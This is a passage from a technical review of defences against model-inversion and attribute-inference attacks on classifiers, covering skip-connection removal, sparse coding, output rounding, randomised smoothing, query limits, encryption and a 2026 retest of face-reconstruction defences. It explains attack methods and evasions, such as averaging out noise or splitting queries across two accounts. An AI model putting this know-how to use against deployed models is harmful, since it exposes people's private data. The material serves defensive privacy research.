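Engineers use these connections because they make deep networks easier to train. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, argue that they help the attacker for the same reason. If $G_{i+1}$ is the gradient when it reaches the block's output on its way back, and $g_i'$ is the derivative of the block's own calculation, the gradient at the block's input is

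$$G_i=G_{i+1}\,\big(1+g_i'(z_i)\big)$$

The skip connection adds 1 to the block's derivative, which lets the gradient through even when the block itself passes back almost nothing. RoLSS removes the skip connections from the last of the network's four stages before training. The gradient travels backwards and reaches that stage first, so weakening it there affects all the earlier stages. The attacker still finds images that the classifier confidently accepts as the target, but fewer of them resemble the person.

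The next table compares the two defences against the same attack on the same set of celebrity faces:

| Defence and network | Classifier accuracy, before and after | Attack accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TL-DMI, ResNet-101 | 94.9%, 90.1% | 83.0%, 31.8% |
| RoLSS, ResNet-101 | 94.9%, 92.4% | 83.0%, 58.7% |
| RoLSS, DenseNet-169 | 94.3%, 72.1% | 77.2%, 6.8% |
| RoLSS, DenseNet-201 | 94.3%, 74.3% | 77.6%, 10.2% |
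| Weakened skips, DenseNet-201 | 94.3%, 93.1% | 77.6%, 65.2% |

RoLSS lowered the ResNets' accuracy by only 2 to 3 points, but two of the DenseNets lost 20 points or more. DenseNets depend more heavily on skip connections, which pass earlier results on to later layers alongside the new ones. Attack accuracy on the DenseNets was very low partly because the classifiers got worse. When Koh and colleagues compared equally accurate DenseNets with and without the connections, attack accuracy differed by about 30 to 35 points.

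Two milder versions recover most of the classifier's lost accuracy but give up much of the protection. One multiplies the signal on the last-stage skip connections by a small factor instead of removing them, as in the table's last row. The other trains with all the connections for the first 5 of 100 rounds and then removes those in the last stage. On ResNet-101, the second version kept classifier accuracy at 94.2%, but attack accuracy was still 77.3%.

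Skip connections have to be absent during training. RepVGG, an existing technique for speeding up networks, trains with skip connections and then merges them into the other parameters. The finished network has no visible skip connections but computes the same function, so the attacker gets the same gradients. In one test, attack accuracy was 85% before merging and 86% after.

The figures for TL-DMI and RoLSS come from the teams that designed them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) include later retests, which belong with the discussion of other defences against image reconstruction.

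### Sparse coding

A *sparse-coding* layer describes its input using only a few patterns from a large learned collection. Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*, built a network called SCA that alternates such layers with ordinary ones. Each sparse layer solves

$$\min_{R}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-R\circledast\Omega\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1$$

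Here $X$ is the layer's input, Ω is the collection of patterns, and $R$ records how strongly the layer uses each pattern. The operation $\circledast$ rebuilds the input from the chosen patterns. The first term penalises a poor rebuild, and the second penalises using many patterns. A larger λ discards more detail, and later layers can't recover what the first sparse layer discards.

The researchers measured how similar the reconstructed images were to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the harder tests, the attacker saw the raw output of an inner layer and held real training images to learn from. These are the results for the largest λ they tried by default, 0.5:

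| Images and what the attacker sees | Similarity, before and after | Classifier accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, predictions | 0.718, 0.440 | 77.9%, 72.3% |
| Faces, last hidden layer | 0.262, 0.001 | 77.3%, 74.1% |
| Medical images, last hidden layer | 0.935, 0.003 | 99.8%, 88.1% |
| Medical images, first layer | 0.776, 0.001 | 99.3%, 90.9% |

SCA worked best against attackers who could see inner layers. Its advantage on faces was smaller when attackers saw only predictions. In that setting, Peng and colleagues' BiDO reached a similarity of 0.514 with a slightly more accurate classifier (72.8%). SCA also lost 8 to 12 points of accuracy on the medical images. Adjusting one setting raised a milder version's accuracy from 94.6% to 97%. On two simpler image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, SCA was more accurate than the undefended network.

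### What these network defences do for tabular data

The papers that introduced TL-DMI, RoLSS and SCA report no attribute inference results, and the defenses' mechanisms suggest they would help little. RoLSS disrupts gradients, but an attacker who wants to know which of three gene variants a patient has doesn't need gradients, because he can try all three and compare the outputs. TL-DMI keeps private data out of the early layers, but the later layers can still learn how the gene affects the dose. SCA's sparse coding discards fine detail, but a record with a dozen fields has far less of it than a photograph. If the gene is one of those fields and the dose depends on it, the network has to preserve information about the gene to predict the dose accurately.

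TL-DMI also needs a large public dataset from which the early layers can learn useful features. Public photographs are plentiful, but a hospital may not find public records with the same fields as its own.

### When a limit is free

A structural limit on an attribute reduces accuracy only slightly when the model can get the same information from other attributes. In the GSS trees, other attributes could apparently replace age or number of children. But leaving such an attribute out is simpler than limiting it, which is why Goldsteen and colleagues did not use the question on X-rated films in their attack tests.

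Limits are more useful when the model needs the attribute for only some people. Suppose a gene changes the right dose only in patients with kidney disease, a tenth of all patients. A decision tree that may split on the gene once, within that group, can be nearly as accurate as an unrestricted tree. For the other nine tenths, changing the gene doesn't change the prediction, so an attacker who tries each variant learns nothing about which one they have. The patients with kidney disease are as exposed as before.

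VKORC1, by contrast, helps predict the warfarin dose for patients in general, so any limit that reduces its importance removes information the model needs.

To find out which case applies, the defender can train three versions of the model: one without limits, one with the limit, and one without the attribute. If all three are about equally accurate, the defender should remove the attribute. If only the version without the attribute is less accurate, the limit has preserved the useful part of the signal. The defender can then run the attacks to see how much of the leak remains. If the limited version is nearly as inaccurate as the one without the attribute, the limit has removed the useful signal too, and the defender has to choose between a less accurate model and tighter control over who can query the more accurate one.

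## Limiting what the model reveals and who can see it

A hospital that needs the more accurate model can keep it and change what it returns or who can use it. These measures don't require retraining, so an owner can add them to a model already in use.

### Rounding, noise and bare labels

Confidence scores give an attacker more information than the predicted label alone. For example, when several candidate values of the sensitive attribute lead the model to the correct label, CSMIA picks the one with the highest score. Rounding the scores can hide the difference between them. In this invented example, three people have high incomes and the attacker wants to know whether each is married. The scores are the model's confidence that each person's income is high.

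| Person | Score if "married" | Score if "single" | Rounded scores | Labels | Attacker concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.8, 0.8 | high, high | nothing |
| B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.9, 0.8 | high, high | married |
| C | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.5, 0.5 | high, low | married |

Rounding scores to one decimal protects A but not B. B's scores differ by only half as much as A's, but they lie on either side of 0.85, so they round to different values. If scores fall evenly between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.02 survives rounding about one time in five, and a difference of 0.1 or more always survives. Rounding doesn't protect C either, because the attacker can see the label, which changes with marital status even though the rounded scores are the same.

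A determined attacker might also get past the rounding for A. They could gradually change another field, such as working hours, and check whether the rounded score changes at a different point for "married" than for "single".

Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding in 2015, but only against face reconstruction. They attacked a simple classifier trained on photographs of 40 people. The attack changes each of an image's 10,304 pixels slightly, measures how the classifier's score for the target person changes, and adjusts the image to raise that score. When they rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face. At 0.1 it produced no image, presumably because such small changes to a pixel rarely moved the rounded score. They did not test an attack adapted to rounding, such as one that makes larger changes.

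Adding random noise to the scores has a similar effect, but if the service draws new noise for every query, an attacker can repeat the query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth. The service can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same query.

Returning only the label stops CSMIA and any other attack that needs scores, but not LOMIA. Mehnaz and colleagues ran both attacks on the same four models, so their results show how much an owner gains by withholding the scores. The table gives the MCC, where 0 is no better than guessing:

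| Model | CSMIA (scores) | LOMIA (labels only) |
|---|---|---|
| Census, decision tree | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Census, neural network | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Social survey, decision tree | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Social survey, neural network | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Withholding the scores weakened the attack on only one model, where the leak was already small. On the census tree, LOMIA predicted that 8,709 of the 8,773 high earners were married, but only 62 of the other 26,449 people. It had in effect learned that high earners are married, and rounding the scores can't hide that rule because it is visible in the labels.

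### Making nearby inputs give the same answer

Researchers developed *certified robustness* to guarantee that small malicious changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer. *Robust Privacy* uses the same guarantee to protect the person the input describes. If all similar records get the same answer, the answer can't reveal which of them the person submitted. An input $x$ has $(R,\alpha)$-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

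$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert<R$$

Someone who sees only the answer can then correctly tell $x$ from one of these neighbours at most $50\% + \alpha/2$ of the time. This limit is 50.5% for α = 0.01, the value used in the paper's experiment on tabular data.

The paper achieves this through *randomised smoothing*. The service makes $N$ copies of the record, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If at least a share $p_A$ of noisy copies would give that answer, and at most $p_B$ would give any other, the radius is

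$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. With σ = 1 and a 90–10 split, $R$ is 1.28. With a 60–40 split it is only 0.25, so people near the model's decision boundary get little protection.

The researchers tested this on 100,000 insurance records with a model that predicts whether someone is high-risk. The secret was the person's age. The attacker knows every other field, sees the answer "high risk", and searches for the lowest age that would still produce it. The years between that age and 60 are the range the attacker can't narrow down any further. These results are for 5,000 noisy copies per query:

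| Noise (σ) | Median range of possible ages | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 years | 100% |
| 0.6 | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| 1.0 | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

At σ = 1, the model lost 16 points of accuracy and the attacker's uncertainty grew by six and a half years, which seems a poor trade. Using more copies improves accuracy and increases the attacker's uncertainty. With 1,000 copies instead of 5,000, the range was 28.4 years and the accuracy was 82.0%, but each extra copy requires another run of the model. The test has no imputation baseline, and an attacker who knows someone's chronic conditions and medications might guess their age more closely without the model. The unprotected model's perfect accuracy also suggests that the risk label follows a fixed rule, which is unusual for medical data.

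The guarantee suits attributes such as age, where hiding the exact value is useful. A gene has only a few variants, so hiding which one a patient has would require $R$ to exceed the distance between them, and then the gene could not affect the model's answer for that patient. The definition is for classifiers, so a warfarin model would have to return dose bands instead of exact doses.

Smoothing did better against face reconstruction. The attacker saw only labels from a classifier of 1,000 people, and succeeded for 73% of targets when there was no defence:

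| Defence | Attack success | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 21% | 98.4% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 8% | 81.6% |
| Random wrong labels | 71% | 95.4% |
| Differentially private training | 44% | 97.3% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 17% | 61.7% |

At σ = 0.1, attack success fell to 4%. The comparison is a poor test of differential privacy as a guarantee because ε was so large, between about 3 million and 115 million. The attack also ran with its recommended settings, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing could try changes larger than $R$.

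Robust Privacy is meant to protect against someone who sees a model's answer about a customer, for instance in a screenshot, and someone who tries to rebuild a face by making many small changes to an input. It gives no guarantee for training records. It also doesn't prevent *model extraction*, in which an attacker trains a copy of the model on its answers. In a test on an image classifier, smoothing reduced the accuracy of both the original and the copies, so the protection came at least partly from making the original worse. The paper suggests limiting queries instead.

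### Explanations of predictions

A service that explains its predictions gives an attacker another output to exploit. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tested three defences against Duddu and Boutet's attack, which predicts a sensitive attribute from the scores an explanation gives each input field. The tests covered four datasets (census, credit, reoffending and hospital records), four explanation methods and two sensitive attributes per dataset, totalling 352 attacks on defended models.

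| Defence | Attacks that became less successful | Largest fall in attack success | Largest rise | Largest loss of model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training data | 48% | 9% | 27% | 12 points |
| Differentially private training | 44% | 37% | 18% | 37 points |
| Noise added to the explanations | 93% | 49% | under 4% | none |

Only the noise worked consistently. A likely reason is that it alters the scores the attacker reads, whereas a model trained with either of the other defences can still rely on the sensitive attribute, and an accurate explanation will show this. Making ε as small as 0.01 didn't help. Before any defence was applied, the attack was less successful on LIME than on SHAP. Both are common explanation methods that change the inputs and record how the output responds.

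Three measures of how faithfully the explanations reflect the model mostly stayed stable after the researchers added noise. This is surprising, because noise that hides the score for race from an attacker should also hide it from a customer who wants to know whether race counted against them. A defender should therefore check the explanation of the sensitive field separately. The service should also return the same noisy explanation whenever a query is repeated, so that an attacker can't average out the noise.

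Noisy explanations don't affect attackers who use only the predictions. A service that doesn't need to explain its predictions can avoid leaking information through explanations by not returning any. A service that does need to explain them could omit the sensitive field's own score, though the study did not test this.

### Limiting queries

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Fredrikson and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 queries for each adjustment to the image when reconstructing a face from confidence scores. They estimated that one reconstruction would take 50 to 80 days on their two larger networks, even with no limit on queries. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day, each adjustment would take about three weeks.

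Attribute inference needs far fewer queries. For an attribute with two values, Mehnaz and colleagues used two queries per person, or 70,444 for all 35,222 people in the census training data. The same limit of 1,000 queries a day would let an attacker test 500 people daily, and it would not hinder someone targeting a single patient.

Limits have more effect when the attacker lacks some of the other fields, because CSMIA then has to try every combination of the missing values:

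| Fields the attacker lacks | CSMIA queries per person |
|---|---|
| Only marital status (the secret) | 2 |
| Occupation as well | 28 |
| Occupation and capital gains as well | 3,360 |

LOMIA avoids this problem because its second model works with missing fields and can make predictions about people the attacker never queried. About a quarter of the census records were usable for training that model, so 1,000 queries would produce roughly 130 training examples. That may well be enough to learn a rule as simple as "high earners are married".

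A query limit mainly defends against face reconstruction and model extraction. To catch attribute inference, the owner could look for queries that are identical except for the sensitive field. An attacker with two accounts could avoid this check by sending one version from each. Restricting accounts to identified staff makes that harder and leaves a record of who asked, but it doesn't stop a staff member with a legitimate account.

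### Withholding the parameters

The clearest gains over imputation came from Jayaraman and Evans's neuron attack, which needs white-box access. Keeping the parameters and activations private may therefore protect people more than altering the outputs, and it doesn't make the predictions worse.

The attacks on BigML's decision trees support the same conclusion. When Fredrikson and colleagues knew the number of training records in each leaf, everyone they flagged had admitted the behavior. With queries alone, 85.7% of the people they flagged for infidelity had admitted it, as had 38.8% of those they flagged for watching X-rated films. Withholding the counts thus made the inferences about X-rated films much less reliable, but hardly protected people from the inferences about infidelity. Even for trees that users could only query, BigML published how common each answer was and how often the tree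 made each kind of mistake. The warfarin-style attack needs those statistics, so an owner should withhold them too, although CSMIA works without them.

Secrecy doesn't protect very simple models. A linear formula with 12 inputs has 13 unknown numbers, and an attacker who can choose the inputs and read exact outputs can solve for all of them with 13 queries. A warfarin dosing formula of this kind is effectively public if anyone can query it freely.

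### Computing on encrypted data

Encryption can hide the parameters even from the people who run the model. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of encrypted collaborative learning by Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, describes two main ways to compute on data without seeing it. With *homomorphic encryption*, a server works on encrypted numbers that only the holder of the key can read. With *multi-party computation*, several servers each hold a random-looking share of every number. For example, if sums wrap around to 0 at 100, shares of 52 and 55 add up to 7. Neither share alone reveals the 7, but servers that pool their shares can recover it.

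The survey is mainly about training, but the same techniques can be used for predictions. A clinic encrypts a patient's record, the servers calculate the dose without seeing the record, and the clinic decrypts the result. This protects the patient from a curious server operator. Encrypting the parameters too also protects them from someone who breaks into one server. Encryption doesn't stop an attacker who sends queries and reads the answers, because the decrypted answers contain the same information as unencrypted ones would. It can make such an attacker harder to catch, since the operator can count encrypted queries but can't see that two of them differ only in the gene.

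The survey reports that encrypted training on outside servers can be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. Training a small network of about 90,000 parameters on one batch of 500 images took 6.5 seconds, or about 20 minutes with the clipping that differential privacy requires. Prediction needs much less calculation than training, but functions that are easy to compute on ordinary numbers still need approximations, which can reduce accuracy.

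Who receives the model also depends on how the organisations train it. In *federated learning*, each hospital trains on its own records and sends only encrypted updates to a central server. Every hospital still receives the model, so each has white-box access. Training on outside servers can keep the parameters hidden from both the hospitals and the servers. The hospitals can decrypt the finished model to run it themselves with less computation, but they then lose that protection.

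### After the weights are out

If the owner publishes the parameters (the *weights*), anyone who downloads them can read the unrounded scores and every activation, skip the smoothing, generate noise-free explanations and run unlimited queries. Only changes made to the data, the training or the model's structure still protect the model. The owner can't remove other people's copies, so the model also remains exposed to attacks invented later.

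A copy trained on the model's answers gives an attacker less than the model itself. The copy's activations differ from the original's, so the neuron attack may not work as well on it. But if the copy predicts the dose accurately, it has probably learned how the gene affects the dose, and the attacker can try every variant on it without the owner knowing.

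## Defences against image reconstruction and how they fared when retested

Researchers have mostly used face classifiers to test how well defences work once a model's weights are released. The attacker has the whole model and tries to reconstruct a likeness of each person the model recognises. By 2024, the designers of several defences had reported cutting the success rate of strong attacks by 60 points or more. In October 2026, a retest changed only two settings of a standard attack, and the attack then succeeded more often against almost every defence.

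### Steering an image generator

Adjusting pixels directly, as Fredrikson and colleagues did in 2015, tends to fail against deeper networks. It produces an *adversarial example*, here an image that the classifier confidently labels as the target although it looks nothing like that person. The generator-based attacks used to test TL-DMI and RoLSS avoid this. Their generator has learned from public photographs to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic face, and the attacker adjusts the numbers instead of the pixels:

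$$\min_z\; L\big(f(G(z)),\,c\big)$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers, $G$ the generator, $f$ the classifier and $c$ the target person. The loss $L$ is small when the classifier assigns a high probability to the generated face being the target. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's name or appearance.

The usual attack on high-resolution images is Plug & Play (PPA). Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, describe its three stages:

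1. **Sampling.** The attacker generates a few thousand random faces and, for each target, picks the 200 that the classifier rates most likely to be that person.
2. **Optimisation.** The attacker adjusts the numbers behind each face in 50 to 70 small steps, following the classifier's gradient. Random cropping at each step makes adversarial examples less likely.
3. **Selection.** The attacker crops and flips each result in 100 random ways and keeps the 50 faces on which the classifier stays most confident.

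Attack accuracy is again the share of reconstructed images that a separate classifier labels as the target. This classifier was trained on the same private photographs as the attacked model and is used in place of a human judge, so a high score means only that the images resemble the target in ways the classifier detects.

Most of the tests below use FaceScrub, with 530 celebrities, or the 1,000 people who have the most photographs in CelebA.

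### Three ways to disturb the search

**Negative label smoothing (NegLS).** A classifier normally trains on labels that give the right person a 1 and everyone else a 0. Label smoothing, a common way to make a model less sure of itself, spreads part of the 1 over all $C$ classes:

$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{C}$$

With three people and α = 0.3, label smoothing changes the label (1, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Struppek and colleagues found that ordinary smoothing raised attack accuracy on CelebA from 81.8% to 92.9%, so they tried negative values of α. At α = −0.3, the label becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). No probability can reach 1.2, so training keeps pushing the model's confidence up, however high it already is.

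An example with three classes of points on a plane illustrates how negative label smoothing hinders inversion. An attack on an ordinary model took 763 steps to reach 95% confidence in the target class. On the negatively smoothed model it took 53 steps and ended far from any of the target's training points. That model was highly confident almost everywhere except near the boundaries between classes, so the attack reached 95% confidence as soon as it crossed one. On real faces, the gradient also kept changing direction from step to step. With a smoothing factor of α = −0.05, attack accuracy on FaceScrub fell from 94.3% to 14.3%, while the classifier's own accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.5%.

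**Planted decoys (Trap-MID).** Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, give each person $y$ a faint pattern $k_y$ and train the model to answer "$y$" whenever an image contains it. They blend the pattern into a photograph $x$ with a small weight $a$:

$$x'=(1-a)\,x+a\,k_y$$

A second network learns to detect the patterns, and the defender adjusts them until that network can barely detect them. It should then be easier for the attacker's search to add the pattern to a stranger's face than to reproduce the target's. Liu and Chen proved that the more effective and less noticeable the decoys are, the more likely they are to mislead the search, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they always will.

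On low-resolution CelebA images, Trap-MID cut the accuracy of the strongest attack from 95.8% to 6.2%, and the classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 81.4%. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate found decoys in 79% of the reconstructions. Trap-MID was less effective against another attack, LOMMA, because LOMMA also trains copies of the classifier. These copies aren't trained on the original's responses to decoys, so they don't learn the decoys. One version of LOMMA still succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 79% against the unprotected model.

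**Randomly erased patches (MIDRE).** Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, cover a square of every training photograph with a uniform colour. The square's size and position change each time the photograph is used, so the model never trains on a complete face. Judging by the model's inner activations, the attack's reconstructions resembled the covered photographs more than the complete ones. In one high-resolution test, covering 40% of each image cut attack accuracy from 88.7% to 27.8%, and the classifier became 1.8 points more accurate. The defence did less well in a test on smaller images, where attack accuracy fell by about 15 points and classifier accuracy fell by 4.

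### The October 2026 retest

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Shailen Smith, Rasmus Torp and Adam Breuer attacked 13 kinds of face classifier. Nine had a defence and one had none. The other three came from ordinary training methods:

- **MixUp** trains on blends of two photographs, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- **Adversarial training** uses photographs that the trainer has altered slightly to fool the model, so that the model learns to resist such changes. The researchers included a mild and a strong version.

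They attacked each kind on FaceScrub and CelebA with two architectures (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169), for 52 models in total. They ran PPA with its published settings, then twice more with a learning rate ten times higher and a different loss. The generator and classifiers stayed the same.

The loss determines how hard the search keeps pushing up the target's score once the classifier is confident. With ordinary cross-entropy, one of the two replacements, the push is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the classifier's confidence in the target, so it fades as $p$ approaches 1. The other replacement applies negative label smoothing, the idea behind the NegLS defence, to the attacker's loss. With α = −0.05, the push is about $1.05-p$, so it never fades completely.

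These are the results for ResNet-152. "Strongest" is the best of the three runs, including the one with published settings.

| Model | FaceScrub: classifier accuracy | Attack: standard, strongest | CelebA: classifier accuracy | Attack: standard, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3%, 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9%, 69.5% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1%, 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4%, 78.1% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4%, 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2%, 52.1% |
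| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1%, 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1%, 51.3% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4%, 63.1% | 53.7% | 4.6%, 7.2% |
| RoLSS, weakened skips | 86.9% | 34.3%, 49.2% | 42.8% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6%, 70.4% | 75.6% | 16.7%, 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1%, 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2%, 30.2% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5%, 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0%, 35.9% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8%, 5.8% | 81.9% | 4.9%, 5.5% |
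| MixUp | 97.1% | 48.8%, 90.6% | 89.9% | 25.6%, 66.8% |
| Adversarial training, mild | 92.8% | 67.6%, 84.2% | 81.8% | 41.5%, 56.9% |
| Adversarial training, strong | 89.1% | 43.0%, 63.2% | 74.8% | 26.6%, 36.4% |

(MID and BiDO penalise information, TL-DMI freezes early layers, and RoLSS removes or weakens skip connections. AT-AT deliberately makes the model easy to fool, and Smith and colleagues treat it as an experimental tool, not a practical defence.)

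Attack accuracy rose for 25 of the 26 models in the table. It rose for the undefended models too, so a defence's protection is best measured against the undefended model under the same conditions. The two defences that work mainly by misleading the attack's search, NegLS and Trap-MID, lost the most protection. On FaceScrub, NegLS seemed to lower attack accuracy by 72 points with the standard settings, but lowered it by only 28 with the strongest. Trap-MID's reduction fell from 42 points to 10. TL-DMI kept most of its protection (67 points, then 51), and RoLSS kept nearly all of it (35, then 34).

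Some of the remaining protection may reflect worse classifiers. In an earlier experiment by the same team, stopping the training of an undefended ResNet-152 at 91.7% accuracy lowered attack accuracy from 88% to 63%. Ho and colleagues had found no such effect in their own early-stopping test, which used a different network. In the retest, the TL-DMI and RoLSS classifiers were both less than 91.7% accurate. RoLSS's strong protection on CelebA came with a classifier that was wrong almost half the time.

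NegLS on CelebA is the clearest exception. Attack accuracy against it hardly rose, from 34.0% to 35.9%, while accuracy against the undefended model rose by 24 points, so NegLS looked better after the retest. This result didn't hold on the other architecture, DenseNet-169, where the strongest attack succeeded 61.1% of the time against NegLS and 67.4% without a defence. MID did well on FaceScrub without losing accuracy, but on CelebA it leaked more than the undefended model. Each combination was tested on one model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

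The new settings do not always strengthen the attack. Against BiDO, cross-entropy with the higher learning rate did worse than the standard attack (57.5% versus 75.4%), though the smoothed loss did better. Smith and colleagues also tried the changes on IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the generator's inner layers as well as its input. There, they helped only against NegLS, raising attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 8.7% to 53.2%, and slightly against the two versions of RoLSS. Against MIDRE, IF-GMI with its published settings reached 77.4%, more than any version of PPA. A defender therefore needs to try several attacks as well as several settings.

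The designers of the defences had tested them against attackers who adapt. Struppek and colleagues had tried a different loss and a higher learning rate against NegLS, but not both at once. Liu and Chen gave their attacker the activations typical of each decoy, which strengthened the attack, though Trap-MID still did better than the other defences they tested. Tran and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the erased patches and accounted for them during the search, but this didn't improve the attack. None of these tests revealed the weakness that combining a higher learning rate with a different loss exposed.

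### How much depends on the judge

The scores also depend on which classifier evaluates the images. Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with the usual classifier and with an adversarially trained one. The results are for FaceScrub and ResNet-152. "Changed" means the smoothed loss and the higher learning rate.

| Model and attack | Usual judge | Robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard | 82.3% | 46.3% |
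| No defence, changed | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| NegLS, standard | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| NegLS, changed | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| Strong adversarial training, standard | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Strong adversarial training, changed | 63.2% | 94.2% |

Strong adversarial training halves the leak as measured by the usual judge but doubles it as measured by the robust judge. This is probably because classifiers recognise faces partly by faint patterns that people can't see, and adversarial training makes them rely more on visible structure such as the shape of the eyes. Each judge would therefore be better at recognising faces reconstructed from a model similar to itself.

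Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual judge understates leakage, particularly for robust models. But the robust judge gave lower scores for most of the other FaceScrub models, so the usual judge might also overstate the leak that a person would see. Neither judge is definitive, and the robust judge is slightly less accurate on real photographs (93.3% against 96.9%). The jump for NegLS appears with both, so it doesn't depend on which judge is used.

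### Resistance to inversion and weakness to adversarial examples

The idea of using a robust judge came from a theory that the same team had proposed earlier in 2026, in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. The designers of MID and BiDO had argued that their defences work because the model retains less information about its training images. Torp and colleagues tested that explanation in three ways:

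- They measured the dependence between the training images and the inner layers, using the measure that BiDO penalises. BiDO with its published settings hadn't reduced it. When they changed the settings so that it fell sharply in most layers, attack accuracy went up slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%.
- They shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that a network could learn them only by heart. It memorised 99.6% of them, but the attack's reconstructions were much further from the real faces than usual.
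- They deleted about 98% of the pixels in every photograph before training. Attacks on the resulting model still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary model of similar accuracy.

The first test undermines BiDO's explanation. The second is weaker evidence against it, because each shuffled class contains photographs of many different people and has no typical face to reconstruct. Those photographs might still be vulnerable to membership inference. In the third test, the remaining pixels were enough to tell people apart, and the generator could fill in the missing ones from what faces generally look like, as imputation does for a missing field.

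Torp and colleagues propose instead that leakage depends on the kind of feature a model uses. *Robust features* are visible and survive small changes to the image. *Non-robust features* are faint patterns that predict the label well but can be erased by a tiny change. An attacker can reconstruct little that looks like a face from a model that relies on non-robust features, but small changes to an image can easily make such a model misclassify it.

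Their strongest evidence is an experiment with *anti-adversarial training* (AT-AT). At each step, the trainer takes a photograph of one person, adds the tiny change that makes the current model answer with someone else's name, and teaches the model that this wrong name is right. Training adds this to the usual loss:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\min_{\delta}L(x+\delta,\,y')$$

Here δ is the tiny change, $y'$ is the wrong name, and λ is the weight of the extra term. The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 classifiers, adding the extra term to five chosen at random. Attack accuracy averaged 84% on the classifiers without the term and 6.5% on those with it.

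The defence leaves the classifier extremely fragile. In the retest, the AT-AT classifier was 94.1% accurate on ordinary FaceScrub photographs. An adversary who could change each pixel by up to 0.00001, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to 11.9%. That change is about 400 times smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, and it hardly affected the undefended model.

Torp and colleagues tested whether existing defences make the same trade by fitting a formula that predicts attack accuracy from a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images and on images altered by three tiny amounts. The formula closely fitted the results for undefended models, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, with a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They did not expect it to hold for defences that disturb the attacker's gradient, and at first its pseudo-R² was only 0.32 for the other defences and training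 methods in the retest.

Smith and colleagues suspected that weak attacks had hidden the relation. They refitted the formula on 16 models of the original four kinds and used it to predict the leakage of 32 others, leaving out AT-AT:

| Attack and judge | Pseudo-R² on the 32 others | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, usual judge | 0.60 | 28 points |
| Strongest attack, usual judge | 0.66 | 21 points |
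| Standard attack, robust judge | 0.70 | 16 points |
| Strongest attack, robust judge | 0.74 | 16 points |

The prediction improved with better attacks, as their explanation requires. A plausible mechanism is that the gradients of robust models trace the eyes, nose and mouth, which a face generator can change. The NegLS model's gradients traced them too, even when the standard attack was failing, which suggests that the information was present all along. But a direct measure of how well the gradients match what the generator can produce predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.09 on the other models.

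An error of 16 points is too large for a robustness test to replace an attack test. Some of the improvement may also come from the judge, since a robust judge gives higher scores to adversarially trained models, which are the most robust in the set. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without making the classifier easier to fool.

### Overconfidence on unfamiliar faces

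In *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026), Zhang, Lan and colleagues measured how confident FaceScrub classifiers were when shown people who weren't in their training data. The undefended model's average confidence in its best match was 0.42, compared with 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE and 0.90 for NegLS. They also trained eight versions of each defence at similar accuracy. The attack succeeded less often against versions that were more confident about people outside the training data (correlations of −0.91 to −0.96).

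The generator's first faces don't match anyone in the classifier's training data. With an ordinary model, the attacker can raise the model's confidence only by moving the face closer to the target. An overconfident model's confidence is already near its maximum while the face is still wrong, so the gradient shrinks and the search stalls.

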